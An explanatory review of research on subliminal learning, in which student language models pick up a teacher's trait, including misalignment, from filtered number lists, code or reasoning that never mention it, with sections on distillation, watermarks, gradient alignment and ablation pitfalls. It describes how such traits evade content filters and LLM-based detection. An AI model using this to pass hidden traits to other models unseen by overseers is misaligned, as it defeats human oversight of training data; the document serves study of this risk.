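# Why neural networks can pass on traits through unrelated data: the explanations and the evidence

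## Background: a trait that passes through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a language model (the student) can acquire a trait from another model (the teacher) by training on text that the teacher wrote, even though the text neither mentions nor suggests the trait. In the best-known case, the text consists only of numbers. For instance, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that tends to name the owl as its favourite animal acquires the same tendency. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described and named the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

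In this literature, a trait is a measurable behaviour. For example, a model that "loves owls" answers "owl" unusually often when asked for its favourite animal. This definition doesn't assume that the model feels anything.

The effect matters in practice because models now help train other models. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that models write training data, filter it, label it and judge the results. A developer who removes every mention of an unwanted trait from such data may still pass the trait on to the new model.

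### Some terms

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers on this topic often use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a publicly downloadable chat model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits (some models treat 711 as a single token, others split it). At each position, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

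A neural network turns input tokens into output logits by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that an experimenter adds to the activations while the model runs. A suitable vector makes the model mention owls or write in a cheerful tone without any instruction to do so.

Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A program measures how badly the model predicted some training text (the loss), computes the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest (the gradient), moves the weights slightly the opposite way, and repeats this with the next batch of text. A chat model starts from random weights, called its random initialisation. It is first pretrained on a huge body of text, then trained further to act as an assistant. Anyone with access to the resulting model can train it on a smaller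 dataset, which is called fine-tuning. In work on subliminal learning, "base model" means the already trained model from which both teacher and student are made, although elsewhere the term often means a model that has only been pretrained.

Distillation is training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs. With hard labels, the student trains on the tokens the teacher produced. With soft labels, it trains to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, so each position in the text carries far more information. Many other authors use "distillation" for both, but *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for soft labels and calls training on the teacher's text "supervised fine-tuning". The standard experiment uses hard labels.

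### The standard experiment

The teacher and student start from the same base model. To make the teacher, the experimenter gives the base model a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation with instructions on how to behave. The prompt in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time" and continues with an instruction to fill answers with this love. The prompt is the only change, so the teacher has the same weights as the base model.

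The teacher then receives thousands of requests to continue a list of numbers. In one request, Feng and colleagues give the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and ask for up to ten more, each with at most three digits, separated by commas and with no other text. Their owl teacher's reply begins 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. Some replies look even less likely to carry a trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) includes one from an owl-prompted version of Gemma, a small Google model. The request contained 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483, and the reply repeated those five numbers twice in shuffled order.

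A filter discards every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. Experimenters typically keep 10,000 to 30,000 pairs of requests and replies.

The student is a fresh copy of the base model. It trains on these pairs without the system prompt about animals. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) write out the loss in *Subliminal Steering*: it is the average, over all pairs, of

−log p(z | x)

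where x is the request, z is the teacher's reply, and p(z | x) is the probability that the student assigns to that reply. Training lowers this quantity, which means that it makes the teacher's number lists more probable as outputs of the student. No term in the loss concerns animals.

In most of these experiments the student's original weights stay fixed and the training goes into a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Nief and colleagues give the formula. For a weight matrix W₀, the adapted matrix is

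W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, r is the rank, and α sets the size of the change. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 64,000. The adapter can therefore change the matrix in only a few directions. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for the downloadable models they tested. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, can change all the weights.

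Finally, the experimenter asks the student about animals, usually with fifty questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word". The experimenter asks each question many times because the student's answers vary randomly. Feng and colleagues collect 20 answers per question, and Nief and colleagues collect 100. The score is the share of answers that contain the animal's name.

This score can miss signs of the trait. Nief and colleagues note that students of a wolf-loving teacher often answer "wolverine", which is close in meaning but is missed by a simple search for the string "wolf". Feng and colleagues found that one-word questions can also miss a trait that did pass. Many of their students answer "Qwen", the model's own name, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mention the teacher's animal when asked for a short story. They recommend measuring both kinds of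 response. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same animal.

Researchers compare the student with two other models. The first is the base model before it trains on the lists, since it may already favour some animals. Nief and colleagues report a rate of 8.9% for "wolf" at this stage. The second is a control student, trained on number lists that the same model wrote without the animal prompt, because training on any number lists might shift a model's answers about animals. Morgulis and Hewitt define a bias as transferred only if the student's probability of giving the target answer is higher than both the base model's and the control's.

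A teacher doesn't need a system prompt to have the preference. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers to have it, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the trait passed from those teachers too. Morgulis and Hewitt replace the prompt with a steering vector. Fine-tuning makes the teacher's weights slightly different from the student's starting weights, whereas a prompted or steered teacher has the same weights and differs only in what happens while it runs.

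### What Cloud and colleagues found

The main result came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary of the study, students of teachers with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favourite. Training on numbers alone does not explain the gap, because both groups of students trained on numbers.

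Traits can also pass through outputs other than numbers. Nature Asia reports the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code, and Blank and colleagues report it for chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer.

The trait can also be harmful. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but the student still produced harmful outputs after training on the rest. Askin and colleagues describe misalignment passing in the same way through code and reasoning traces. Morgulis and Hewitt, however, describe transferred misalignment in general as diffuse, with the student behaving worse overall but not acquiring any specific disposition, and they call the effects modest. The press summary includes the study's caveat that favourite animals and trees are simple traits,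 and that how more complex ones might pass needs further research.

According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, but in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models but does not disclose how the fine-tuning works, and outsiders cannot inspect the weights or activations. Researchers therefore study the mechanism almost entirely in smaller, downloadable models. Because the original effect was weaker and less regular in those models, an explanation that fits Qwen may not fit GPT-4.1.

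Two further findings shaped the later debate. The first is that the trait mostly failed to pass between different models. *Beyond Owls*, by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), three of whose four authors also worked on the original study, restates this most clearly. The preference for owls passes when teacher and student come from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This counts against the most obvious explanation, that the numbers contain some subtle hint about owls which the filter missed. A hint that depended on common knowledge (thirteen for bad luck, or nine for a cat's lives) should work on any model trained on enough human text. Later work has found some weak transfer between different base models.

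The other finding is that attempts to detect the trait in the data failed. Hadley and Gultepe describe two methods that Cloud and colleagues tried. The first was to ask other language models to judge whether a trait was present in the number lists. The second was to put hundreds or thousands of examples in a model's input and see whether it could name the animal from reading them. The second failure is more informative because it separates reading from training. The lists change a model's answers when gradient descent uses them to alter its weights, but they do little when they are only part of its input. These failures don't prove that the lists contain nothing meaningful, and Hadley and Gultepe allow that there might be a meaningful signal too weak for these methods to detect.

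When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within the replies, the effect disappeared. Shuffling does not change how often each number appears, so the signal in those data cannot consist only of certain numbers appearing more often than usual. The order of the numbers, or the way each one follows from those before it, must also matter.

### Two meanings of "shared initialisation"

Papers on subliminal learning often state that the teacher and student must have a shared initialisation. "Shared initialisation" has two meanings, and a lot of later confusion comes from mixing them up.

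In one sense, two networks share an initialisation if they had the same random weights before any training. They may then train on different data for different lengths of time and end up very different. This sense applies to the small classifiers of handwritten digits that Cloud and colleagues used to illustrate the effect.

In the other sense, two models share an initialisation if they start from the same trained base model. Blank and colleagues use the term this way, and the standard experiment uses models that share an initialisation in this sense. This is a much stronger condition, because a teacher and student made from one copy of Qwen share its architecture, its pretraining text, the order of that text and everything the network learned from it, as well as the random weights that Qwen began with.

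The trained base model includes all of these, so the standard experiment cannot show which of them the transfer depends on. The failed transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen cannot show this either, because the two models come from different developers and differ in much more than their random starting weights. Testing whether the random weights matter in themselves would require language models that share those weights but differ in their later training, or the reverse.

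*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* conflates the two senses by using "weight initialization" for both the digit classifiers and the language models. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the structures linking a bias to particular numbers are accidental, so two networks would have to start out very similar to end up with the same ones. This argument concerns training from random weights, but their students and teachers are copies of finished Gemma and Llama models, so the experiments don't test it.

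*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a research note by Long and Paulo (2026), shows why the distinction matters. Without using a teacher, they trained models on uniformly random numbers, left selected numbers out of the loss, and thereby changed which animal the models named as their favourite. The numbers that worked best varied between models, even between those built by the same training recipe with different random seeds and a different data order. Two models can therefore have the same design and the same kind of training and still link numbers to animals differently.

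### The puzzle

The numbers don't mention owls, but training a model on them changes its answers about owls. This takes two steps, and only the second is really strange. First, one model's trait affects the numbers it generates. Then, training on those numbers gives the trait to another model.

The owl prompt must change how likely the teacher is to produce particular numbers. If the probabilities were the same as the unprompted model's, the teacher's student could not differ systematically from the control student. This effect is not very surprising, because the system prompt is part of the teacher's input, and the input affects the activations that determine the probability of every token, including numbers. A sentence about owls can make 571 slightly more or less likely for no reason a person would recognise.

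For the trait to pass on, training on those slightly altered numbers must change the student's answers about animals. Nief and colleagues observe that a natural solution to the training task would be simply to memorise the teacher's distribution of digits. A student that did this would achieve a low loss on the number lists and go on answering questions about animals as before. The data doesn't rule out this solution, and the loss doesn't reward the student for naming an owl. Yet gradient descent often arrives at a different solution, in which the weight changes that fit the numbers also change the student's favourite animal to the one in the teacher's system prompt, which was never in the student's training data.

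## What a model's outputs reveal about the model

Researchers knew long before subliminal learning that a model's outputs contain more than its answers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted a small network to match a large one, and they found the probabilities the large network gave to wrong answers useful for this. A network that classifies photographs gives every category a probability. For a photograph of a BMW, it gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". These ratios show which things the network treats as similar, and therefore how it generalises. In their slides, they call this information "dark knowledge".

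### Dark knowledge

One example in the slides is a picture of a dog. The large model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, "cat" 0.1, "cow" one in a million and "car" one in a billion. The hard label is just "dog". With N categories, a hard label supplies at most log N bits of information, which is about 3.3 bits for ten categories. The soft label also shows that the model gives "cow" a thousand times the probability of "car".

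Such tiny probabilities have almost no effect on the training loss, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them. If zᵢ is the logit for category i, its probability becomes

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T moves them closer together. At T = 10, the four probabilities for the dog picture become about 0.46, 0.37, 0.12 and 0.06, and the student now has a real incentive to match all of them.

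Their experiment on handwritten digits shows how much a student can learn this way. A small network made 146 errors on the test images when it trained on ordinary labels, but only 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. When the researchers removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set, the new student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors came from one number in the output head, the bias for "3", which was much too low. After the researchers raised it, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, though this figure is slightly inflated because they chose the correction that worked best on the test set. The student could learn about threes because the soft label of every other digit includes a probability for "3", which is higher for images that look a little like a 3.

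The large and small networks had different numbers of units, so the student could not have shared the teacher's starting weights. The student didn't need them, because the soft labels reflected real similarities between shapes and included an entry for the missing digit, whereas the owl teacher's number lists have no entry for owls.

### Memorised examples that the student never trained on

Soft labels can also reveal facts that have no structure. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a teacher on random inputs with random labels until it had memorised them. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of these examples and tested it on the others. Random labels can't be predicted from one another, so a student that beats chance on the held-out examples must have got the information from the teacher.

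Their largest test used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. Students trained on soft labels for 20%, 50% or 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, respectively, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

A linear classifier is the simplest case in which a student can recover labels that its teacher memorised but the student never saw. Suppose the teacher has 1,600 weights and has memorised 2,000 random yes-or-no labels. Its logit for an input is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, so each logit gives the student one linear equation in the teacher's weights. With logits for 1,600 of the examples, the student has as many equations as unknowns. It can solve for the teacher's weights and then compute the labels of the other 400 examples. In the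 experiment, accuracy on the held-out examples passed 99% when the student had almost exactly as many logits as the teacher had weights.

Networks with a hidden layer have two ways to fit the soft labels. Some students memorised the soft labels they trained on and got only part of the held-out examples right. With enough examples, others switched abruptly to a solution that matched the teacher on every input, and their accuracy jumped to 100%. A student that finds this solution acquires all of the teacher's behaviour, including behaviour its training examples didn't cover. But this can't fully explain the owl results, because the number lists contain perhaps 100,000 numbers, far too few to determine seven billion weights from scratch. In the standard experiment, though, the student already has the weights of the prompted teacher.

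Behrens and Zdeborová also tested a task with a rule, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. Their teacher had memorised part of the addition table without learning the rule. At T = 10, students with enough soft labels correctly answered memorised sums held out of their training, but did as badly as the teacher on sums it had not memorised. At T = 0.1, where soft labels are nearly the same as hard labels, the students no longer depended on the teacher, and some learned the rule. The small probabilities also mattered in the experiments with random labels, where setting the smallest entries of each soft label to zero lowered accuracy on the held-out examples.

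These datasets are artificial, and the evidence from more realistic ones is mixed. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr et al.) found that distillation alone gives training data only limited privacy. But *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* (Luo et al., 2026) found that on classification benchmarks, distillation removes most of the leakage from test data, with rare exceptions.

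### Marks in ordinary text

The standard experiment on subliminal learning trains the student on hard labels, which are tokens sampled from the teacher, so the student never gets the teacher's probabilities. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) say they would expect hidden biases to pass through soft labels, which include those probabilities, but find it surprising that the biases pass through sampled tokens alone.

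Sampled text reveals a lot about which model wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. It was right on 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. Telling apart four sizes of Qwen2.5 was harder. Accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

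Most of this signal is in the choice of words. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words, and above 91% after another model paraphrased the responses or translated them into Chinese. It was still 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries of the responses. The classifier could barely distinguish between responses that a single model generated with different sampling settings.

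Students inherit these habits of wording and formatting. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on responses from Llama, a family of models from Meta, and another copy on responses from Gemma. A classifier then told the two students apart with 98.9% accuracy. This transfer works between different model families, but it isn't subliminal, because the student imitates words and formatting that are visible in its training text. A filter that keeps only numbers removes both. Word order also matters little here, whereas the order of the numbers in the owl teacher's lists does matter.

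Statistical watermarks are a closer comparison, because they have no meaning and readers can't see them. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) used a scheme in its main experiment that selects a random quarter of the vocabulary, based on a secret key and the two preceding tokens, and raises the logits of the tokens in that quarter. Anyone with the key can work out the favoured quarter at each position and count how many of the text's tokens fall inside it.

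Sander and colleagues fine-tuned students on 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, a varying share of which came from a watermarked model. When the share was 5%, a test with full access to the student gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, meaning that a student not trained on marked text would produce such a strong result less than once in 100,000 tests. But the trace was weak. The ordinary watermark detector failed on the student's own text because the student reproduces the mark only after token combinations that occurred in the marked training data. The researchers had to supply such contexts and score up to millions of tokens.

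A newer method can detect the trace more easily. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 students of 24 designs on mathematical reasoning from one watermarked teacher, then compared two detectors on the students' outputs. One counts favoured tokens, as before. The other computes the gradient of a separate, unmarked model on the text and checks whether it is more similar to the gradient from teacher text marked with the real key than to those from text marked with 999 decoy keys. For the watermark that depended on the shortest stretch of preceding text, the gradient method identified 79% of the students and the token count 29%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But for a small Gemma model that had barely learned the mathematics, the gradient method caught 7% of students and the token count 88%. The gradient method also did no better than chance when a tenth or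 less of the training text was marked.

A model can pass on a trait without supplying any text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), student models received only numerical scores from an evaluator model, and a watermark still passed into the form of their answers and their choice of solution strategy.

So students can pick up statistical patterns that no human would notice, but the watermark results don't fully explain the preference for owls. A student of any design can acquire the watermark by imitating the training tokens that contain it. The watermark also seems to appear mainly on material similar to the data that carried it. When Chang and colleagues tested students of the mathematics data on general chat questions, their gradient method flagged 1% of the students at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is no better than chance. That does not prove the watermark was absent, but the preference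 for owls clearly appears on questions that have nothing to do with number lists.

### How weak evidence adds up

A large enough sample of a teacher's outputs reveals its probabilities. Suppose a model without the trait picks each of 1,000 numbers equally often. The trait raises the probability of half the numbers from 0.001 to 0.0011 and lowers the rest to 0.0009. A soft label would show this whole pattern at a single position, but it takes many hard labels to show it because each is only one number drawn from those probabilities.

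The evidence that a number provides for the trait is the natural logarithm of its probability with the trait divided by its probability without it. The unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A favoured number gives ln 1.1, or +0.095 nats, and a disfavoured one gives ln 0.9, or −0.105. The teacher with the trait produces favoured numbers 55% of the time, so the average is

0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.005 nats

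If the draws are independent, the evidence simply adds up:

| Data from the teacher | Average evidence for the trait | Effect on the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One number | 0.005 nats | × 1.005 |
| One list of ten numbers | 0.05 nats | × 1.05 |
| 10,000 lists | about 500 nats | × roughly 10²¹⁷ |

A single list reveals almost nothing about this teacher. Nearly half of the teacher's lists would point slightly the wrong way, because they happen to contain five or fewer favoured numbers, but the whole dataset leaves no doubt that the teacher favours those numbers.

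The same holds in less simple cases. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* that the average evidence for the trait in a prompted teacher's replies equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reply probabilities with and without the prompt. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is above zero whenever the prompt changes the probabilities at all, even though individual replies can count against the trait. In real lists, the shifts are uneven and depend on the preceding numbers, and some positions (divergence tokens) may provide much more evidence than others.

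Outputs can be strong evidence that the teacher has some trait without showing which one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), the teacher's favourite colour was emerald, but training on its outputs raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". The calculation gives the amount of evidence in the data, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will use that evidence, or why using it would change an answer about animals.

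### Information depends on the reader

Only someone who knows which numbers the trait favours can use the 500 nats. They can count how many of the dataset's 100,000 numbers are favoured. The expected count is 55,000 with the trait and 50,000 without it, and the actual count typically differs from the expected one by only about 160.

Suppose someone knows only that the plain model picks every number equally often. In the dataset, each of a thousand numbers appears about 110 or 90 times instead of the expected 100. Chance alone could easily shift one count by ten, but shifts of this size across all thousand numbers make the counts noticeably too uneven. This person can therefore tell that something has changed the model, but not whether it was a prompt about owls, wolves or the weather. Someone who doesn't know the plain model's frequencies has nothing to compare the counts with.

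Whether a trait is "encoded in the data" therefore depends on the information available to whatever reads the data, which can be a person, a statistical test or a training procedure. Watermarked text, for example, looks like ordinary prose to most people, but someone with the key can detect the watermark. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic gives the example of a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as good as random to the players, but someone who knows pi can recognise the source from a record of the game.

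A student that starts from the teacher's weights is a special reader in this sense. It has no list of the numbers that the owl prompt favours, but its weights determine which numbers those are. Given the owl prompt, the untrained student would assign every number exactly the same probability as the teacher does, and without the prompt it would match the plain model. The connection between owls and certain numbers is already in the student before training begins. Hadley and Gultepe consider this connection accidental, but the student is a special reader whether or not they are right.

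A model with these weights failed to name the animal when it was given the lists only as input. Training uses the weights differently, because the gradient for each list depends on all the connections the model uses to compute its probabilities, including any that also affect its answers about owls.

A student made from a different base model than its teacher has different connections. Long and Paulo's result with random numbers suggests that lists favouring owls under one model's weights might favour another animal, or none, under a second model's. Liu and colleagues propose that transfer between models depends on how much of the teacher's shift also appears in the student's own probabilities. In their experiments, transfer between models was much weaker than transfer within one model.

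## What evidence would explain the effect

To explain subliminal learning, researchers have to trace a path from a sentence about owls in the teacher's prompt to the word "owl" in the student's answers. The path has five links:

1. The trait shifts the teacher's output probabilities.
2. The shift survives sampling and filtering, so it is present in the training data.
3. The gradient that the data produces in the student has a component towards the trait.
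4. The optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, accumulates that component over many steps.
5. The changed weights alter the student's answers to unrelated questions.

If any link fails, the trait doesn't pass. The student's final answers don't show which link failed, so each one needs its own test.

### How to test the links

To test whether the trait shifts the teacher's probabilities, researchers can score the same number lists with and without the trait prompt. Blank and colleagues did this with lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher and found a loss of 0.727 nats per token without a system prompt and about 0.586 with the cat prompt. Some of this gap may come from having any system prompt at all. Liu and colleagues control for this by comparing the trait prompt with the average of several neutral ones. The matching intervention is to keep the prompt, cancel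 its effect on some of the teacher's activations, and check whether the probabilities return to normal.

Researchers can use the same score to check whether the shift survives sampling and filtering, if they compute it only on replies that passed the filter. They can also change the data and train a new student on it. Blank and colleagues, for example, had a language model discard lists with possible references to cats, such as 9 (for nine lives) or 99, 97, 116 (the character codes for the letters of "cat"). The preference still transferred, so the effect doesn't depend on references that the filtering model could recognise.

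Testing the gradient requires a second loss, one that is low when the student shows the trait. Call its gradient g_trait, and call the gradient of the ordinary training loss g_data. A small training step of size η changes the trait loss by approximately

−η (g_data · g_trait)

If the product in brackets is positive, training on the numbers also strengthens the trait. Liu and colleagues made a similar calculation for 1,000 individual lists, using a measure of how far the student had moved towards the trait. Lists with more evidence for the trait tended to have a larger effect on this measure, but the correlations were weak, between 0.05 and 0.27. The correlations were almost the same when the researchers actually took the training steps.

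The clearest test of accumulation uses a much smaller network. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran the handwritten-digit version of the experiment on a network with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same random weights and trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classifies 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

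The two gradients in this experiment were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of the steps. Whenever it was positive, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of g_data that pointed along g_trait:

g_data − [(g_data · g_trait) / ‖g_trait‖²] g_trait

Accuracy on digits fell to 10%, but the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. At a cosine of 0.0075, the removal reduces a training step's expected progress on the main task by less than 0.01%.

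This is strong evidence that a tiny component, repeated over many steps, produces the trait in this network. But the intervention removes the component only when it would help the trait and keeps it when it would hurt, so it pushes against the trait, and the student's loss on digits did rise markedly. Removing the component at every step would be a cleaner test. When Kitkana and Arora only weakened the alignment, mostly in the first of five passes through the data, the student still reached 49%.

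For language models, the evidence on accumulation is less direct. Liu and colleagues sorted number lists by their evidence for the trait, divided them into ten groups and trained a student on each group. After 200 steps, a group's average evidence correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far its student had moved towards the trait. These correlations are across ten group averages, and averaging alone removes much of the noise. They could therefore be stronger than the weak single-step correlations, which are for individual lists, even if the signal did not grow during training.

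A student can also move towards a trait without showing it. Liu and colleagues' measure rose clearly in Llama students of a whale-loving teacher, but they named the whale only 0.61% of the time, up from 0.47% before training.

Tests of the student's answers therefore need to be sensitive. Besides asking for a favourite animal, Feng and colleagues give the student the beginning of an answer, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measure the probability that the next word is the target animal. This can reveal a shift too small to appear in sampled answers.

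The opposite error is to conclude that a student has acquired the trait when it says "cat" to everything. Blank and colleagues found that a model under very strong steering names the target animal even when asked for its least favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the usual tests can't distinguish a student that acquired the teacher's preference from one that acquired only the concept of the preferred thing. Zhao and Zhong found that related traits rise together in clusters, so it also helps to measure traits that the teacher did not have.

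Experimenters can test which weight changes produce the answers by switching them on and off. Nief and colleagues activated the student's adapter only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its default system prompt, and this recovered most of the effect.

Researchers can also separate the teacher's contribution to transfer from the student's. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) took 13 snapshots of Pythia-160M, a small open model, at different points in its pretraining. They made a teacher and a student from each snapshot and tested every pair. Some snapshots worked better as teachers than as students, and others worked better as students. In 13 such grids of pairs, a formula that multiplied one number for the teacher by one for the student, with a correction for how close the snapshots were, accounted for about 95–98% of the variation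 in transfer. So when a trait fails to pass between two copies of one model, that model might still be a good teacher for another student.

An experiment by Hadley and Gultepe shows why this separation is useful. They added random noise to all of a model's weight matrices and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became much stronger, but the result doesn't show whether the noise strengthened the signal in the numbers or made the student more responsive to it.

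### What each kind of evidence can show

A correlation can suggest a mechanism, but something else may cause both quantities. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen and found that students mostly picked up a preference for the same animals that a steering vector could make the model name (a rank correlation of 0.75). Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia, but could no longer detect it after they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. The models and teachers differed, so this doesn't refute the result in Qwen, but the strength of the teacher's preference still needs to be ruled out as an explanation there.

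Removing a component tests whether the trait depends on it. If the trait disappears, the component was necessary under those conditions, but its role may not be specific to the trait. For example, a student model that can no longer process questions will also stop answering "cat". Researchers therefore need to check that the model's other behaviour remains intact and that removing a random component of the same size weakens the trait less.

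Inserting a component into an untouched model tests whether that component is sufficient to produce the trait. Nief and colleagues copied activations from the early layers of a student into the base model, which then showed the trait. Sufficiency doesn't prove that the student normally produces the trait this way. The prompt "You love cats" is also sufficient to make a model love cats, but the student has no such prompt. Removal and insertion are more convincing together. Blank and colleagues did both for steering vectors and found large but incomplete effects.

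The most demanding test of an explanation is whether it can predict, before training, which traits and which pairs of models will show transfer. Steering did fairly well on this test. The four animals that steering never produced in Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not pass to students either. But steering worked well for peacocks, and they passed to students only after the researchers extended training from two passes through the data to ten.

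Before training each student, Liu and colleagues used it to score lists from another model's teacher, and selected those that scored as the strongest evidence for the trait. In five of six cross-model pairings for owls, the selected lists scored higher on average than lists from a teacher built on the student's own model. Yet the preference passed more weakly in all six. A student's scores before training are therefore not enough to predict transfer between models.

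### How ablation and patching can mislead

Ablation removes a component of a model, and activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Both can put the model into a state it never enters in normal use. If an experimenter sets a component to zero and the trait disappears, the cause may be general disruption. It is safer to replace the component with its value from a real run. Blank and colleagues do this when they test students, replacing only the part of the activations along the steering vector with the base model's value.

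*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how even values from real runs can combine into an unnatural state. Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, (a, b). Later layers ignore a, which varies with the input. They would respond to b, but b is always zero. The state is (2, 0) in one run and (0, 0) in another.

Now an experimenter patches only the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from the first run into the second. The runs differ by √2 along this direction, so the patch adds

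√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

This sets b to 1, which never happens normally, and the output changes. The diagonal direction works, but the model doesn't use it. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, and researchers have disputed whether it explains one of the published cases.

Copying the whole state reveals the problem in this example, because it gives (2, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this comparison in general and prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, patching the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, sets b to −1 and cancels the change.

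This also happens in real models. In a small Qwen model given film reviews, a direction trained to change the verdict moved the output three times as far as copying the whole state did. Most excesses of this kind disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, from rewarding ever larger effects to matching the whole state's effect. A large effect may therefore reflect how researchers searched for the direction.

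Blank and colleagues' steering vectors are average differences between activations, so no training objective inflates them. But the researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each experiment. To insert the teacher's vector into Qwen, they used layer 23 and three times the average shift that the prompt causes there. A shift this large may never occur in the prompted teacher. For removal, they used a vector from layer 20, so the two tests don't use exactly the same direction.

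A failed insertion or a successful removal can also be misleading, because different parts of a model interact. Nief and colleagues found little of the trait when they switched the adapter off at the "Qwen" position and left it on everywhere else. They caution that computations at the other positions may interfere with each other, so some smaller set of positions might still produce the trait. Blocking one route during training may also lead the model to learn another. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work on broader misalignment in which blocking certain internal features worked in short training runs, but the bad behaviour later returned.

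### The facts to be explained

Any account of subliminal learning has to cover at least four findings.

- Transfer is strong within a model and weak between models. Blank and colleagues' Qwen students of a cat-loving teacher named the cat 68% of the time, up from 2%. Students made from four other sizes of Qwen changed by less than four percentage points, mostly in the wrong direction or not measurably. But Tang and colleagues detected some transfer even between small models that differed in both their random initialisation and the order of their pretraining data.

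- Results vary greatly between traits and random seeds. In Liu and colleagues' Qwen experiments, students named the whale 48% of the time on average and the cat only 6.5%. The standard deviation for the whale was 30 points, so one training run says little. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the number lists explains more of the variation than the seed used to train the student.

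- The order of the numbers matters much more in some models than in others. Shuffling them sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Tang and colleagues went further and replaced every number with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher began its replies with each number. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer remained, but in OLMo, another open model family, only 5–36% did. Tests on Pythia snapshots showed that the share depended mainly on the teacher, which suggests that models differ in how a trait shifts their outputs.

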